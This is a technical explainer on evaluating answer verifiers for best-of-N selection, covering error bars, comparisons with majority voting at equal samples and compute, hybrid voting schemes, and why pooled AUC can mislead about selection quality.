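Suppose two test sets each have 1,000 problems. The generator always solves 900 problems in the easy set and 200 in the hard set, and the rest are mixed. On the mixed problems, single-sample accuracy is 30% and coverage is 90%. A poor verifier picks a correct answer on 36% of the mixed problems, and a good one does so on 78%.

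| | Easy set, poor verifier | Easy set, good verifier | Hard set, poor verifier | Hard set, good verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 93.0% | 93.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Best-of-N accuracy | 93.6% | 97.8% | 48.8% | 82.4% |
| Coverage | 99.0% | 99.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Share of the gap closed | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Accuracy on mixed problems | 36% | 78% | 36% | 78% |

Someone who saw only the second row might prefer the poor verifier, with 93.6%, to the good one, with 82.4%. Even on the same easy set, the two verifiers are only 4.2 points apart. The last two rows don't change with the number of easy problems, because a problem that is always solved adds the same amount to all three averages and so cancels out of the share.

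Accuracy on mixed problems can be higher than coverage because coverage is measured over all problems, including those the generator never solved. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, tested a verifier on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The verifier selected correctly on 96.9% of mixed problems, while the generator's coverage with 32 samples was 91%.

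Which of two verifiers selects better can depend on problem difficulty, and even the average over mixed problems can hide this. In *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), verifiers that judge a response as a whole selected better on hard problems, while verifiers that judge each step selected better on easier ones. An evaluation with enough problems should therefore break its results down by solve rate.

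### Error bars and comparisons

The evaluator can get a confidence interval by resampling whole problems, as with false positive rates. For the share closed, the evaluator recalculates all three averages in every resample.

Problems that share a source should be resampled together, so *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions under written rules, resamples whole groups of linked items. It also uses the same 2,000 resamples for every model being compared, which keeps the comparison paired.

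Pairing, or testing two verifiers on the same problems and candidates, greatly reduces the margin of error on the difference between their accuracies. Suppose verifier A picks correctly on 210 of 300 problems and verifier B on 225. If they chose from different candidates for different problems, the margin of error on the five-point difference would be seven points. If they chose from the same candidates for the same problems, with only B right on 30 problems and only A right on 15, the margin would be 4.3 points, because problems on which both succeed or both fail no longer add noise. B's lead would then probably be real.

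Choosing the best N after seeing the curve overstates the result. If accuracy is 71% at N = 8, 73% at N = 16 and 72% at N = 32, the peak at N = 16 may be luck. The evaluator should choose N on the development problems and report the accuracy at that N on the test problems. The same applies to choosing among verifiers. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) accounts for this choice in its error bars by resampling whole videos and selecting the verifier again in each resample.

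A related mistake is to report the winner's verifier score as a measure of quality. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that this score can be higher than the one the winner would get if the same judge scored it again, because a candidate often wins partly through a lucky score. Using a fresh score for the winner removes that bias, but even a high score doesn't show that the answer is correct, as with the $42 solution, which scored 0.999.

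### Certifying a whole curve

Ordinary error bars hold for each N separately. On a curve with 64 points, the true accuracy has many chances to fall outside one of them, so they are unreliable for choosing N from the plot. Sarkar and Baichoo construct a band that has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy at every N up to a limit at once. A reader can therefore study the plot first and still rule out as most accurate any N whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.

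Such bands normally require many answers. Generating 64 answers to each of 100 questions, 6,400 in all, gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-N accuracy at every N up to 64. But a standard design with a fixed sample size needs 192,000 answers to produce a band of ±3.1 points.

Sarkar and Baichoo reduce the number of draws needed by treating the benchmark as a fixed list of questions. At N = 64, about three quarters of the variance in whether a submitted answer is correct comes from differences between questions. That variance adds to the error of the estimate if each draw is from a random question, but not if the audit samples every question equally often. Their procedure works as follows.

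1. In each round, generate a fresh sequence of answers to every question and note whether the top-scoring answer among the first N is correct, for each N.
2. Group the rounds in pairs, and count the questions on which the two rounds disagree. If the system is right half the time on a question, the rounds disagree half the time. If it is right 98% of the time, they disagree only 4% of the time. The count therefore measures the noise within questions directly.
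3. Narrow the band according to that noise. Once the band is narrow enough at some N, stop working on that N, and shorten the sequences when only small values remain.
4. Stop when the band is narrow enough everywhere, or at a final round fixed in advance.

This scheme requires few labels because an answer needs one only when its score is higher than every earlier score in the sequence. With 64 answers and no ties, that happens about five times on average. This could make larger tests of proofs practical, though the other answers would have no labels for testing another verifier.

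On 185 stored sets of scored answers for which the exact curve could be calculated, the method needed 74% as many answers as the most efficient competing method for N up to 64, and 53% as many for N up to 1,024. Over these and 32 further sets, its bands never missed the curve in 3,255 runs. A bootstrap band missed in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%, which isn't much worse than the 5% it is supposed to allow. The method does badly when the reader needs only a rough estimate. With a band of ±6.3 points, it needed more answers than the best competitor on all 185 sets.

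In a new study of 100 MMLU-Pro questions, it certified the curve with 79,133 answers for $1.91, compared with $4.61 for the fixed-size design. Coverage rose from 73.6% with one answer to 96.0% with 64, but best-of-N accuracy rose only to 76.7%, so the verifier achieved about 14% of the possible gain. The verifier scored each answer by the average log-probability the generator assigned to it, so the result doesn't apply to trained verifiers.

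The certificate covers only those 100 questions. To extend it to similar questions, Sarkar and Baichoo add √(ln(2K/α) / (2m)) to the margin, where K is the largest N, m is the number of questions and α is the additional risk of error. With K = 64, m = 100 and α = 5%, that adds 20 points. Reducing this to three points takes over 4,000 questions. The formula is cautious, and an ordinary interval for a single N chosen in advance would be about ±8 points. Still, for most readers the number of questions matters more than how precisely the curve is estimated on a fixed list.

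### Answers from outside the candidate set

A verifier that scores candidates one at a time can only select one of them, but a verifier that reads them all together and names an answer can choose one that no candidate gave. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measured how often this happens with multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and a second model then viewed frames from the video, read the eight answers and picked a letter.

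Up to about 13% of a verifier's picks were letters that none of the eight sampled answers gave. The usual scoring counts such a pick as a success if it is correct, even though the verifier solved the question itself instead of selecting an answer. The study's stricter rule counts a correct pick only if it matches one of the eight answers. The table shows both scores for two strong verifiers.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Picks from outside the set | Usual accuracy | Strict accuracy |
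|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | Muse Spark 1.1 | 4.7% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| TempCompass | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.8% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| MLVU-Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | 5.0% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| MLVU-Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% | 70.9% | 69.1% |
| VRBench | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1.7% | 87.8% | 87.7% |
| VRBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

How much outside picks inflate the result depends on how often they are correct as well as how often they occur. More than 80% were correct on TempCompass, but about a quarter or fewer were on MLVU-Test. The inflation can also change a conclusion. On a fourth benchmark, Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over majority voting shrank from 3.1 points to 1.8 under the strict rule and is no longer treated as established in the study.

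The usual accuracy is appropriate if you want correct answers and don't mind where they come from. The strict accuracy is appropriate for claims about selection and for calculating the share of the gap closed. Coverage counts only answers in the set, so including correct picks from outside it could push that share above 100%.

Strict scoring misses some cases where the verifier solves the question itself, because the answer it works out will usually be among the eight candidates. The study therefore also ran each verifier without the candidates and subtracted its accuracy without them from its accuracy with them. On TempCompass, the difference for Muse Spark 1.1 was −1.1 points, so the model did better answering alone than choosing among Qwen's answers. A large positive difference doesn't show that a verifier is good, because a weak model can gain more from the candidates than a stronger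 one. On Video-Holmes, the weak Phi-3.5-Vision gained 19.3 points and reached 51.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 7.9 points and reached 62.0%.

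## Comparing the verifier with majority voting

A verifier can close much of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage and still be useless if majority voting closes more of it. Majority voting uses the same candidates as best-of-N and needs no second model, training data or further model calls. Montgomery and colleagues drew 32 candidates per AIME 2024 problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Their small discriminative verifier raised accuracy from 67.0% for a single sample to 79.1% for best-of-32, but majority voting scored 83.4%.

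### What voting converges to

Suppose a generator gives the correct answer to a problem with probability p and its most common wrong answer with probability q. As the number of samples N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so majority voting converges to the correct answer when p is larger than q and to a wrong answer when p is smaller. The correct answer can therefore win with less than half of the votes.

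For example, two problems might each have a solve rate of 30%. On the first, the wrong answers are scattered, with probabilities of 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%. On the second, one common mistake has a probability of 40%, and three other wrong answers have 10% each. The table gives the approximate chance that the majority vote is right.

| N | Scattered errors | One common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
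| 64 | 75% | 17% |
| 256 | 97% | 3% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With 64 or more candidates, coverage is practically 100% on both problems. A perfect verifier would solve both, while majority voting becomes certain to fail on the second as the number of candidates grows. Over a whole benchmark, majority voting's accuracy levels off at the share of problems whose most frequent answer is correct.

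How fast it gets there depends on how close the contest is. For the correct answer to beat a single rival 95% of the time, voting needs about

N = 2.7 × (p + q − (p − q)²) / (p − q)²

candidates. With 30% against 20% that is about 130, and with 30% against 29% it is about 16,000.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A vote among 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because most of the losses were small and some of the gains were large. For example, voting can lose at most 20 points on a question where 20% of samples are correct and a wrong answer is more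 common, but it can gain 60 points where the correct answer is the most common at 40%.

The counts are also high largely because these models are weak on this benchmark. A model that arbitrarily favored one of four options on each question would favor the correct one on a quarter of the questions, so voting would hurt on about three quarters. Llama-3-8B is close to that. A system can avoid these losses only if it can predict where voting will hurt. Bahuguna tried submitting the leading answer after eight samples if at least 75% of them agreed, and voting among 64 otherwise. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of that achieved by voting on every question.

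Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared voting with the greedy answer, which a model produces by always taking the most probable next fragment of text. They tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at two levels of numerical precision, on GSM8K and MATH problems. Replacing the greedy answer with a vote among five samples made a correct answer wrong on 3% to 10.5% of problems and a wrong answer correct on 4% to 12.5%. Voting corrected more answers than it made wrong in seven of the eight combinations of model, precision and dataset. In the eighth, it made 14 of 200 answers wrong and corrected 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When voting replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the correct answer was among the five samples in 42% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and precision, so a good verifier could have selected it.

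### Which answers count as the same

Voting needs a rule for deciding whether two answers are equal, and the rule has to work without the reference answer. Suppose that on the problem with scattered errors, the generator writes the correct answer as "1/2" in 16% of samples and as "0.5" in 14%. A program that compares text counts these as two different answers, each less frequent than any wrong answer at 20%. Voting now converges to a wrong answer even though the generator hasn't changed. A rule that is too lenient causes the opposite error by combining votes for answers that differ.

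Poor grouping makes the verifier look better by comparison, because best-of-N scores candidates one at a time without grouping them. The vote should therefore use equivalence rules as good as the answer checker's. Evaluators also have to state how they handle ties and samples without a usable answer. Bahuguna drops such samples before the vote and breaks ties alphabetically, while Yang and colleagues break ties by the total log-probability of the samples that gave each answer.

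Majority voting doesn't work for most proofs and programs, or for free text such as summaries, because the samples rarely match. Programs can still be grouped by their outputs on the same inputs, but that requires running them and having suitable inputs. Where voting isn't possible, the verifier should at least beat a random pick and a simple rule, such as taking the shortest candidate.

A simple rule can be a strong baseline even where majority voting works. Korman compared several such rules on mixed Countdown problems with 32 samples each. A random pick was right on 56.1% of problems, majority voting on 75.3%, and the sample with the shortest reasoning on 86.9%. Long reasoning on Countdown often means that the model has tried many combinations without success. On GSM8K, however, the shortest sample did worse than majority voting, at 69.9% against 75.4%.

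### Comparing at equal compute

A comparison at equal N leaves out the cost of the verifier. That cost is large for a generative verifier, especially one that checks each candidate several times and averages its verdicts. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, therefore compared the two methods at equal compute. If a system draws S candidates and writes V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a candidate, the total cost in units of one candidate is

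cost = S × (1 + λV).

Majority voting uses no verifier, so V = 0. The trained verifiers in the study wrote checks about twice as long as the solutions. With 32 checks per candidate, generating and checking one candidate takes about as much compute as generating 65 solutions, so best-of-4 takes about as much compute as a vote among 260 candidates.

For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the verifier with 32 checks needed only a quarter as many candidates as majority voting to match it, but eight times as much compute. The verifier therefore looked better than voting at equal N and worse at equal compute. The same pattern held in the other settings, though the compute multiple varied widely. In each row of the table, the verifier was the same model as the generator or a fine-tuned copy of it.

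| Model | Verifier | Problems | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting's best result | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | accuracy nearly doubled | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | prompted | GPQA Diamond | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
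| QwQ-32B | prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting was more accurate at low budgets in all six settings. The verifier was more accurate at high budgets because voting had stopped improving, at around 128 candidates for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, while the verifier could still find correct answers that were in the minority. Its advantage was greatest on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, its accuracy was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms.

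Some of the verifier's gains over voting at high budgets are too small to be certain. The team used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA Diamond, so a 2.5% gain on GPQA is fewer than two problems. The evidence that voting is more accurate for the same compute at low budgets is stronger, because the result recurs across models and datasets. But how much more compute the verifier needs to match voting depends on how good the verifier is. A trained version of Llama-3.1-8B needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one for the same accuracy. These models are all old, and a stronger verifier could overtake voting at a much lower budget.

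Dividing a generative verifier's budget badly between candidates and checks can also easily make it look worse than it is. Singhi and colleagues measured many combinations for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and found that, with ten times the budget, it was best to sample about 3.7 times as many candidates and run 2.5 times as many checks on each. A fair curve for the verifier uses the best division at every budget, chosen on development problems.

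### Cheap verifiers and weighted votes

A discriminative verifier adds little compute. Montgomery and colleagues timed the generation and verification of 32 AIME 2025 solutions on a single H100 GPU. Generating the solutions took 1,434 seconds, and the discriminative verifier scored them in 1.66 seconds. The generative verifier Heimdall, checking each solution twice, took 3,424 seconds. With a discriminative verifier, almost the entire compute budget can go to generating candidates, so comparing it with majority voting at equal N is nearly fair.

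On its own, the low-compute verifier still did worse than majority voting on three of four benchmarks. It became useful when the team combined its scores with the vote.

| Method, N = 32 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
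| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Weighted voting adds up the verifier scores of all candidates with the same answer and submits the answer with the highest total. Pessimistic verification takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with few votes. For an answer with n votes, the penalty is α × ln N / (n + 1). With α = 0, only the average score counts, and with a very large α, the rule becomes majority voting. The team used α = 0.5. (Huang, Tang and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated proof-checking method.)

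On Tim's cable bill, both rules correct best-of-8's mistake. The three $34 solutions together contribute 0.93 + 0.88 + 0.62 = 2.43, while the $42 solution contributes 0.999. Under pessimistic verification, $34 wins more narrowly, by 0.55 to 0.48.

With many candidates, weighted voting submits the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. On the problem with one common mistake, the correct answer, at 30%, beats the wrong one, at 40%, if its average score is more than 4/3 as high. Average scores of 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.5 for the wrong one are enough, since 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, but 0.8 and 0.7 are not. On the problem with scattered errors, the verifier can overturn a correct vote only if it gives one of the wrong answers, each at 20%, an average score more than 1.5 times the correct answer's. A mediocre verifier can therefore help a little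 when the vote is close without doing much harm elsewhere.

The combined methods gained 0.5 to 2.5 points over voting in the table, and up to 5.1 points on AIME 2025 at other values of N. The paper's headline gain of up to 15.3% on AIME 2025 is over generative verification at the same running time, not over voting. The paper's margins of error for AIME are about half a point, but they only reflect variation in which candidates were drawn. Each AIME year has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem.

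Counting no compute for the verifier also ignores its training, for which the team sampled ten solutions to each of 32,000 problems. Those solutions came from ten models, including the generator in the table, so the gain may be smaller with a generator whose solutions were not in the training data.

### Majority-of-the-Bests

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two signals differently, by taking a vote among best-of-N winners. Best-of-N depends partly on luck, since a fresh set of candidates may produce a different winner. If the correct answer wins 45% of such repetitions and each wrong answer wins less often, best-of-N is right 45% of the time, but a vote among the winners of many repetitions would almost always be right.

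Repeating best-of-N with fresh candidates would be expensive, so the method reuses the ones it has.

1. Draw N candidates and score them once.
2. Pick m of them at random, allowing repeats, and note the answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Do this about 10,000 times and submit the answer that wins most often.

Only the first step uses a language model. The table applies the method to Tim's problem with m = 2.

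| Answer | Votes | Highest score | Total score | Share of random pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34 | 3 | 0.93 | 2.43 | 51.6% |
| $42 | 1 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 23.4% |
| $30 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 12.5% |
| $36 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 10.9% |
| $26 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.6% |

The $42 solution wins every pair that includes it, but most pairs don't include it. With m = 8, it would be in 66% of the draws and win them all, so the method would give the same answer as best-of-8. m therefore has to be well below N. Rakhsha and colleagues found that setting m to the square root of N works about as well as choosing it with a more elaborate procedure.

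The method beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations of three generators, two reward models and five benchmarks. The results for 500 MATH problems with 128 candidates each also include plain and weighted voting. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Generator and reward model | Best-of-N | Voting | Weighted voting | Majority-of-the-Bests | Gain over best-of-N | Gain over voting |
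|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 51.55% | 60.65% | 62.90% | 62.90% | 11.35 | 2.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 52.20% | 52.90% | 53.85% | 56.15% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ArmoRM | 60.60% | 66.40% | 67.10% | 68.50% | 7.90 | 2.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRM | 56.65% | 60.65% | 63.55% | 64.30% | 7.65 | 3.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 54.95% | 52.90% | 56.15% | 57.45% | 2.50 | 4.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 63.95% | 66.40% | 67.45% | 69.95% | 6.00 | 3.55 |

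### Why a hybrid has to beat both of its parts

In the first row of the table, the 11-point gain over best-of-N shrinks by four fifths when the baseline is majority voting. Most of that gain came from counting answers, which doesn't require a reward model.

If a verifier assigned random scores, best-of-N would pick an answer at random, so its accuracy on AIME 2024 would be the single-sample accuracy of 67.0%. Weighted voting with the same scores would come close to the 83.4% accuracy of plain voting. An evaluation that compared weighted voting only with best-of-N would therefore show a gain of about 16 points, even though the verifier's scores contain no information about which answers are correct.

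Best-of-N is still needed as a baseline, because voting isn't always the stronger part. In the row for Gemma-2-9B and GRM, best-of-N beats voting by two points, so the hybrid gains 4.55 points over voting but only 2.50 over best-of-N. The fair measure of a hybrid is its gain over the better part, provided the evaluator uses development problems to determine which part is better.

A hybrid can also do worse than both voting and best-of-N. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-3B scored 76.2% with voting and 77.7% with best-of-N, using GRM's scores. Weighted voting with the same scores got only 54.9%. One possible cause is negative scores, which some reward models produce. If ten candidates share an answer and each scores −0.2, their total is −2, and the answer loses to a single candidate with −0.5. Summing therefore penalizes popular answers. Converting the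 scores to a positive scale first would avoid this penalty. Majority-of-the-Bests, which uses only the order of the scores, reached 77.4%.

### Splitting the results by whether the vote is right

A verifier adds something to voting only where it picks a correct answer that the vote would have missed. The most telling comparison therefore separates the problems on which the vote is right from those on which it is wrong. Among mixed problems, let v be the share on which the vote is right. Let K be the share of these on which the verifier also picks a correct answer, and R the share of the others on which it does. Then

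verifier accuracy = v·K + (1 − v)·R,

and the verifier beats voting only if

(1 − v)·R > v·(1 − K).

If the majority vote is right on 75% of mixed problems, a verifier that gets 5% of those wrong has to get more than 15% of the rest right to beat the vote. If the vote is right on 90%, the same verifier has to get more than 45% of the rest right.

Korman reports a split of this kind. The verifier is an inverse reasoning model, trained to write the reasoning that leads from a problem to a given answer. It scores a candidate by the probability it assigns to the candidate's reasoning, given the candidate's answer. The generator and the verifier both come from Qwen3-0.6B. The table divides the mixed problems by whether correct candidates made up less than half of the 32 samples.

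| | Problems | Random pick | Voting | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct candidates in the minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, correct candidates in the majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, correct candidates in the minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, correct candidates in the majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

The verifier and voting had similar accuracy over all mixed GSM8K problems (76.5% and 75.4%), but they failed on different problems. Compared with voting, the verifier solved about 27 more of the problems where the correct answer was in the minority and about 23 fewer of those where it was in the majority. This suggests trying a hybrid such as weighted voting, which would keep many of the clear-majority answers that this verifier overturned.

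On Countdown, the verifier chose the correct answer for most of the problems where that answer was in the minority, and it almost never chose a wrong answer where the majority was correct. But a short program can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic, so the task doesn't require a trained verifier. The GSM8K result is a better guide to tasks whose answers are harder to check, though it comes from one very small model.

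Voting still got 38.8% of the minority problems right on Countdown, because a correct answer with less than half of the votes can win if the remaining votes are split among several wrong answers. Dividing the problems by whether the correct answer is the most frequent one separates those that voting gets right from those it gets wrong, and gives K and R directly. The evaluator should recheck the reference answers for the problems that voting gets wrong, since faulty references tend to be more common among them.

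### A protocol for a fair comparison

The selection test described earlier, with 64 candidates per problem, is enough for the whole comparison if the verifier uses little compute. If the verifier uses a lot of compute, majority voting needs more than 64 candidates.

1. **Fix the rules on the development problems.** These are the grouping of answers, the treatment of ties and unusable answers, and any settings of a hybrid, such as α or m.
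2. **Use the same candidates for every method.** Voting, best-of-N and the hybrid then differ only in how they choose, and the evaluator can compare them problem by problem.
3. **Plot all curves to the same N.** The plot should also include single-sample accuracy and coverage. The formula for best-of-N doesn't work for voting, but the evaluator can draw a few thousand random subsets of each size from the pool and average the results. Comparing best-of-64 with a vote among eight would credit the verifier with the effect of 56 extra candidates.
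4. **Plot the same results against compute.** If checking one candidate costs c times as much as generating it, best-of-N costs as much as a vote among N × (1 + c) candidates.
5. **Report K and R as well as the overall difference and its confidence interval.**

The number of extra votes in step 4 ranges from almost none to thousands. The table uses compute figures that Montgomery et al. and Singhi et al. measured or assumed.

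| Verifier | Cost of checking one candidate, relative to generating it | Votes for the price of best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| discriminative, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.02 | 33 |
| Heimdall, one check | 1.55 | 82 |
| trained Llama-3.1-8B, 32 checks | 64 | 2,080 |

The additional candidates for voting need no verifier scores, and an answer checker can label them with little computation. The evaluator can stop sampling candidates once the voting curve is flat and extend the curve as a horizontal line. Singhi and colleagues did this in some of their comparisons.

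If the system may stop sampling early, the average number of candidates drawn replaces N. A verifier can stop at the first candidate with a high enough score, whereas voting must continue until one answer is clearly ahead. Korman compared the two on mixed problems. On Countdown, the verifier reached 76.7% with about two candidates on average, slightly more than voting achieved with all 32. On GSM8K, the verifier led voting by 74.7% to 69.4% with about two candidates, but by only 76.2% to 75.6% with about eight. A comparison at N = 32 alone would not have shown that the GSM8K verifier's main advantage is needing fewer candidates.

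## Testing whether a benchmark score predicts selection

Choosing the verifier with the highest published accuracy or AUC avoids running a full selection test on every available one, but it works only if verifiers that score higher on the benchmark also pick correct answers more often. The most common reason they may not is that a published AUC usually compares candidate answers to different problems, while selection only compares candidates for the same problem.

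### Two kinds of pair

Pooled AUC compares pairs of correct and wrong candidates from across the whole test set. Within-problem AUC compares only pairs from the same problem, then averages the results over the problems that have both correct and wrong candidates.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two problems and ten candidates for each. On the first problem, nine candidates are correct and all ten score 1. On the second, one candidate is correct and all ten score 0. Across both problems, ten candidates are correct and ten are wrong, so there are 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate.

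| Pairs | Number | Correct one scores higher | Tied | Wrong one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Different problems | 82 | 81 | 0 | 1 |

With ties counting half, the pooled AUC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. But the scores only indicate which problem is easy, so the AUC within each problem is 0.50, and best-of-N with these scores is no better than a random pick.

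In general,

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC over same-problem pairs) + (1 − λ) × (AUC over different-problem pairs),

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18. In real test sets it is far smaller. If Q problems have equally many candidates, and their solve rates have mean p̄ and variance V, then

λ = [p̄(1 − p̄) − V] / [Q × p̄(1 − p̄)],

which is never more than 1/Q, however many candidates the generator draws. With 300 problems, λ is at most 0.33%. If a verifier went from random to perfect ranking within every problem, and its comparisons across problems stayed the same, its pooled AUC would rise by less than 0.002.

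*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) draws two consequences from the same formula. A score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUC of exactly 0.5, because it gives every candidate for the same problem the same value. If a test set has one candidate per problem, λ is zero, so even a very high pooled AUC could come entirely from recognising easy problems.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Two artificial scores show both extremes on a test of 300 problems with solve rates spread evenly between 10% and 90%, as in the selection test specified earlier. The first gives every candidate its problem's solve rate. The second ranks every correct candidate above every wrong one for the same problem, but each problem's scores lie in a separate range, assigned at random.

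| Score | Pooled AUC | Within-problem AUC | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate of the problem | 0.77 | 0.50 | same as a random pick |
| Perfect ranking, random level for each problem | about 0.50 | 1.00 | equal to coverage |

Pooled AUC ranks these two scores in the wrong order for best-of-N. It would be a better guide for rejection sampling, where the same threshold has to work on every problem, so the second score would fail badly.

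### How far apart the two figures are

Several studies from 2026 report both figures for the same scores. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues measured five models' certainty while the models wrote solutions to AIME and GPQA Diamond problems. One of their measures, the logit gap, is the difference in log-probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the solution. Iyengar examined a verifier on proposed fixes for the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) predicted whether programs would pass their tests, mostly with predictors trained on programs in a different language. Bulut trained a probe, a small classifier, on a model's internal state after the model had written only four tokens of its solution to a MATH problem.

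| Score | Within-problem AUC | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues) | 0.583 | 0.799 |
| Verifier of software fixes (Iyengar) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Predictors of program correctness (Campos and colleagues) | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| Probe after four fragments (Bulut) | 0.496 | 0.849 |

The first two rows have almost the same pooled AUC, but the software verifier is much better at telling apart candidates for the same problem. For the logit gap, an average of 99.05% of the pairs compared candidates from different problems, so its weak within-problem result had almost no effect on the pooled one. The software verifier's scores also vary with difficulty (its average score for a task has a correlation of 0.59 with the task's solve rate), but it keeps most of its ability to separate right from wrong answers when the candidates are for the same task.

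The probe is the extreme case. After four fragments there is hardly any solution to judge, so a within-problem AUC near 0.5 is unsurprising. The pooled 0.849 is more worrying, because it would look good in a published table. Bulut also built a predictor that reads neither the problem nor the solution and scores each attempt by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. On 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, its pooled AUC was 0.873. A verifier must beat that on a pooled test before its AUC can count as evidence that it examines the solution.

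Pooled AUC can also rank real predictors in the wrong order. Campos and colleagues tested five predictors for Qwen3-Coder on a new programming language. The simplest was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct. It had the lowest pooled AUC, 0.755, while the four predictors that used the model's internal state scored between 0.790 and 0.810. But it had the highest AUC within problems, 0.629. The differences within problems were small, so this is weak evidence that it would select better than the others.

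This evidence comes mostly from signals that take little compute, which a model produces while writing or in a single pass over its own program. Iyengar's verifier is closer to the verifiers that systems use for selection, and it has the smallest gap. A strong verifier that works through each solution might have an even smaller gap, but the gap has to be measured for each verifier.

Recognising difficulty helps decide how much computation to use on a problem. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues drew up to 256 solutions per problem but stopped once 32 had a sufficiently certain opening. This reduced the computation used for generation by 82%, while the accuracy of majority voting fell only from 78.7% to 78.4%. A high pooled AUC is a good reason to try a score for this purpose, or for flagging problems that need a human check.

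### From pairs to a choice among several

Within-problem AUC is also called pairwise accuracy, because you can estimate it from pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate for the same problem. As Tim's problem showed, it is easier for a verifier to score a correct candidate above one wrong candidate than above every wrong candidate in a larger set.

If a verifier scores every correct candidate above every wrong one, best-of-N submits a correct answer whenever there is one, so its accuracy equals coverage and no other way of choosing among the candidates can beat it. This guarantee does not extend to a nearly perfect verifier, although the result is sometimes taken as a reason to maximise AUC.

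Suppose a problem has one correct candidate and m wrong ones, drawn independently. Let F be the share of the generator's wrong answers that score below the correct candidate. The average of F over correct candidates is the within-problem AUC, a. The correct candidate beats all m wrong ones with probability F^m, and the average of F^m lies between a^m and a.

| Within-problem AUC | Correct pick from 1 correct and 3 wrong | Correct pick from 1 correct and 7 wrong |
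|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 97% to 99% | 93% to 99% |
| 0.90 | 73% to 90% | 48% to 90% |
| 0.70 | 34% to 70% | 8% to 70% |
| Random pick | 25% | 12.5% |

A verifier selects as well as its pairwise accuracy allows if most of the correct candidates beat every wrong one and the rest lose to every wrong one. It selects as badly as that accuracy allows if the same small group of wrong answers outscores every correct candidate, as the $42 solution did on Tim's cable bill. In that case, a verifier with a pairwise accuracy of 70% can do worse among eight candidates than picking at random. Which case applies depends on the strict, high-threshold part of the ROC curve, which matters more as the number of candidates grows.

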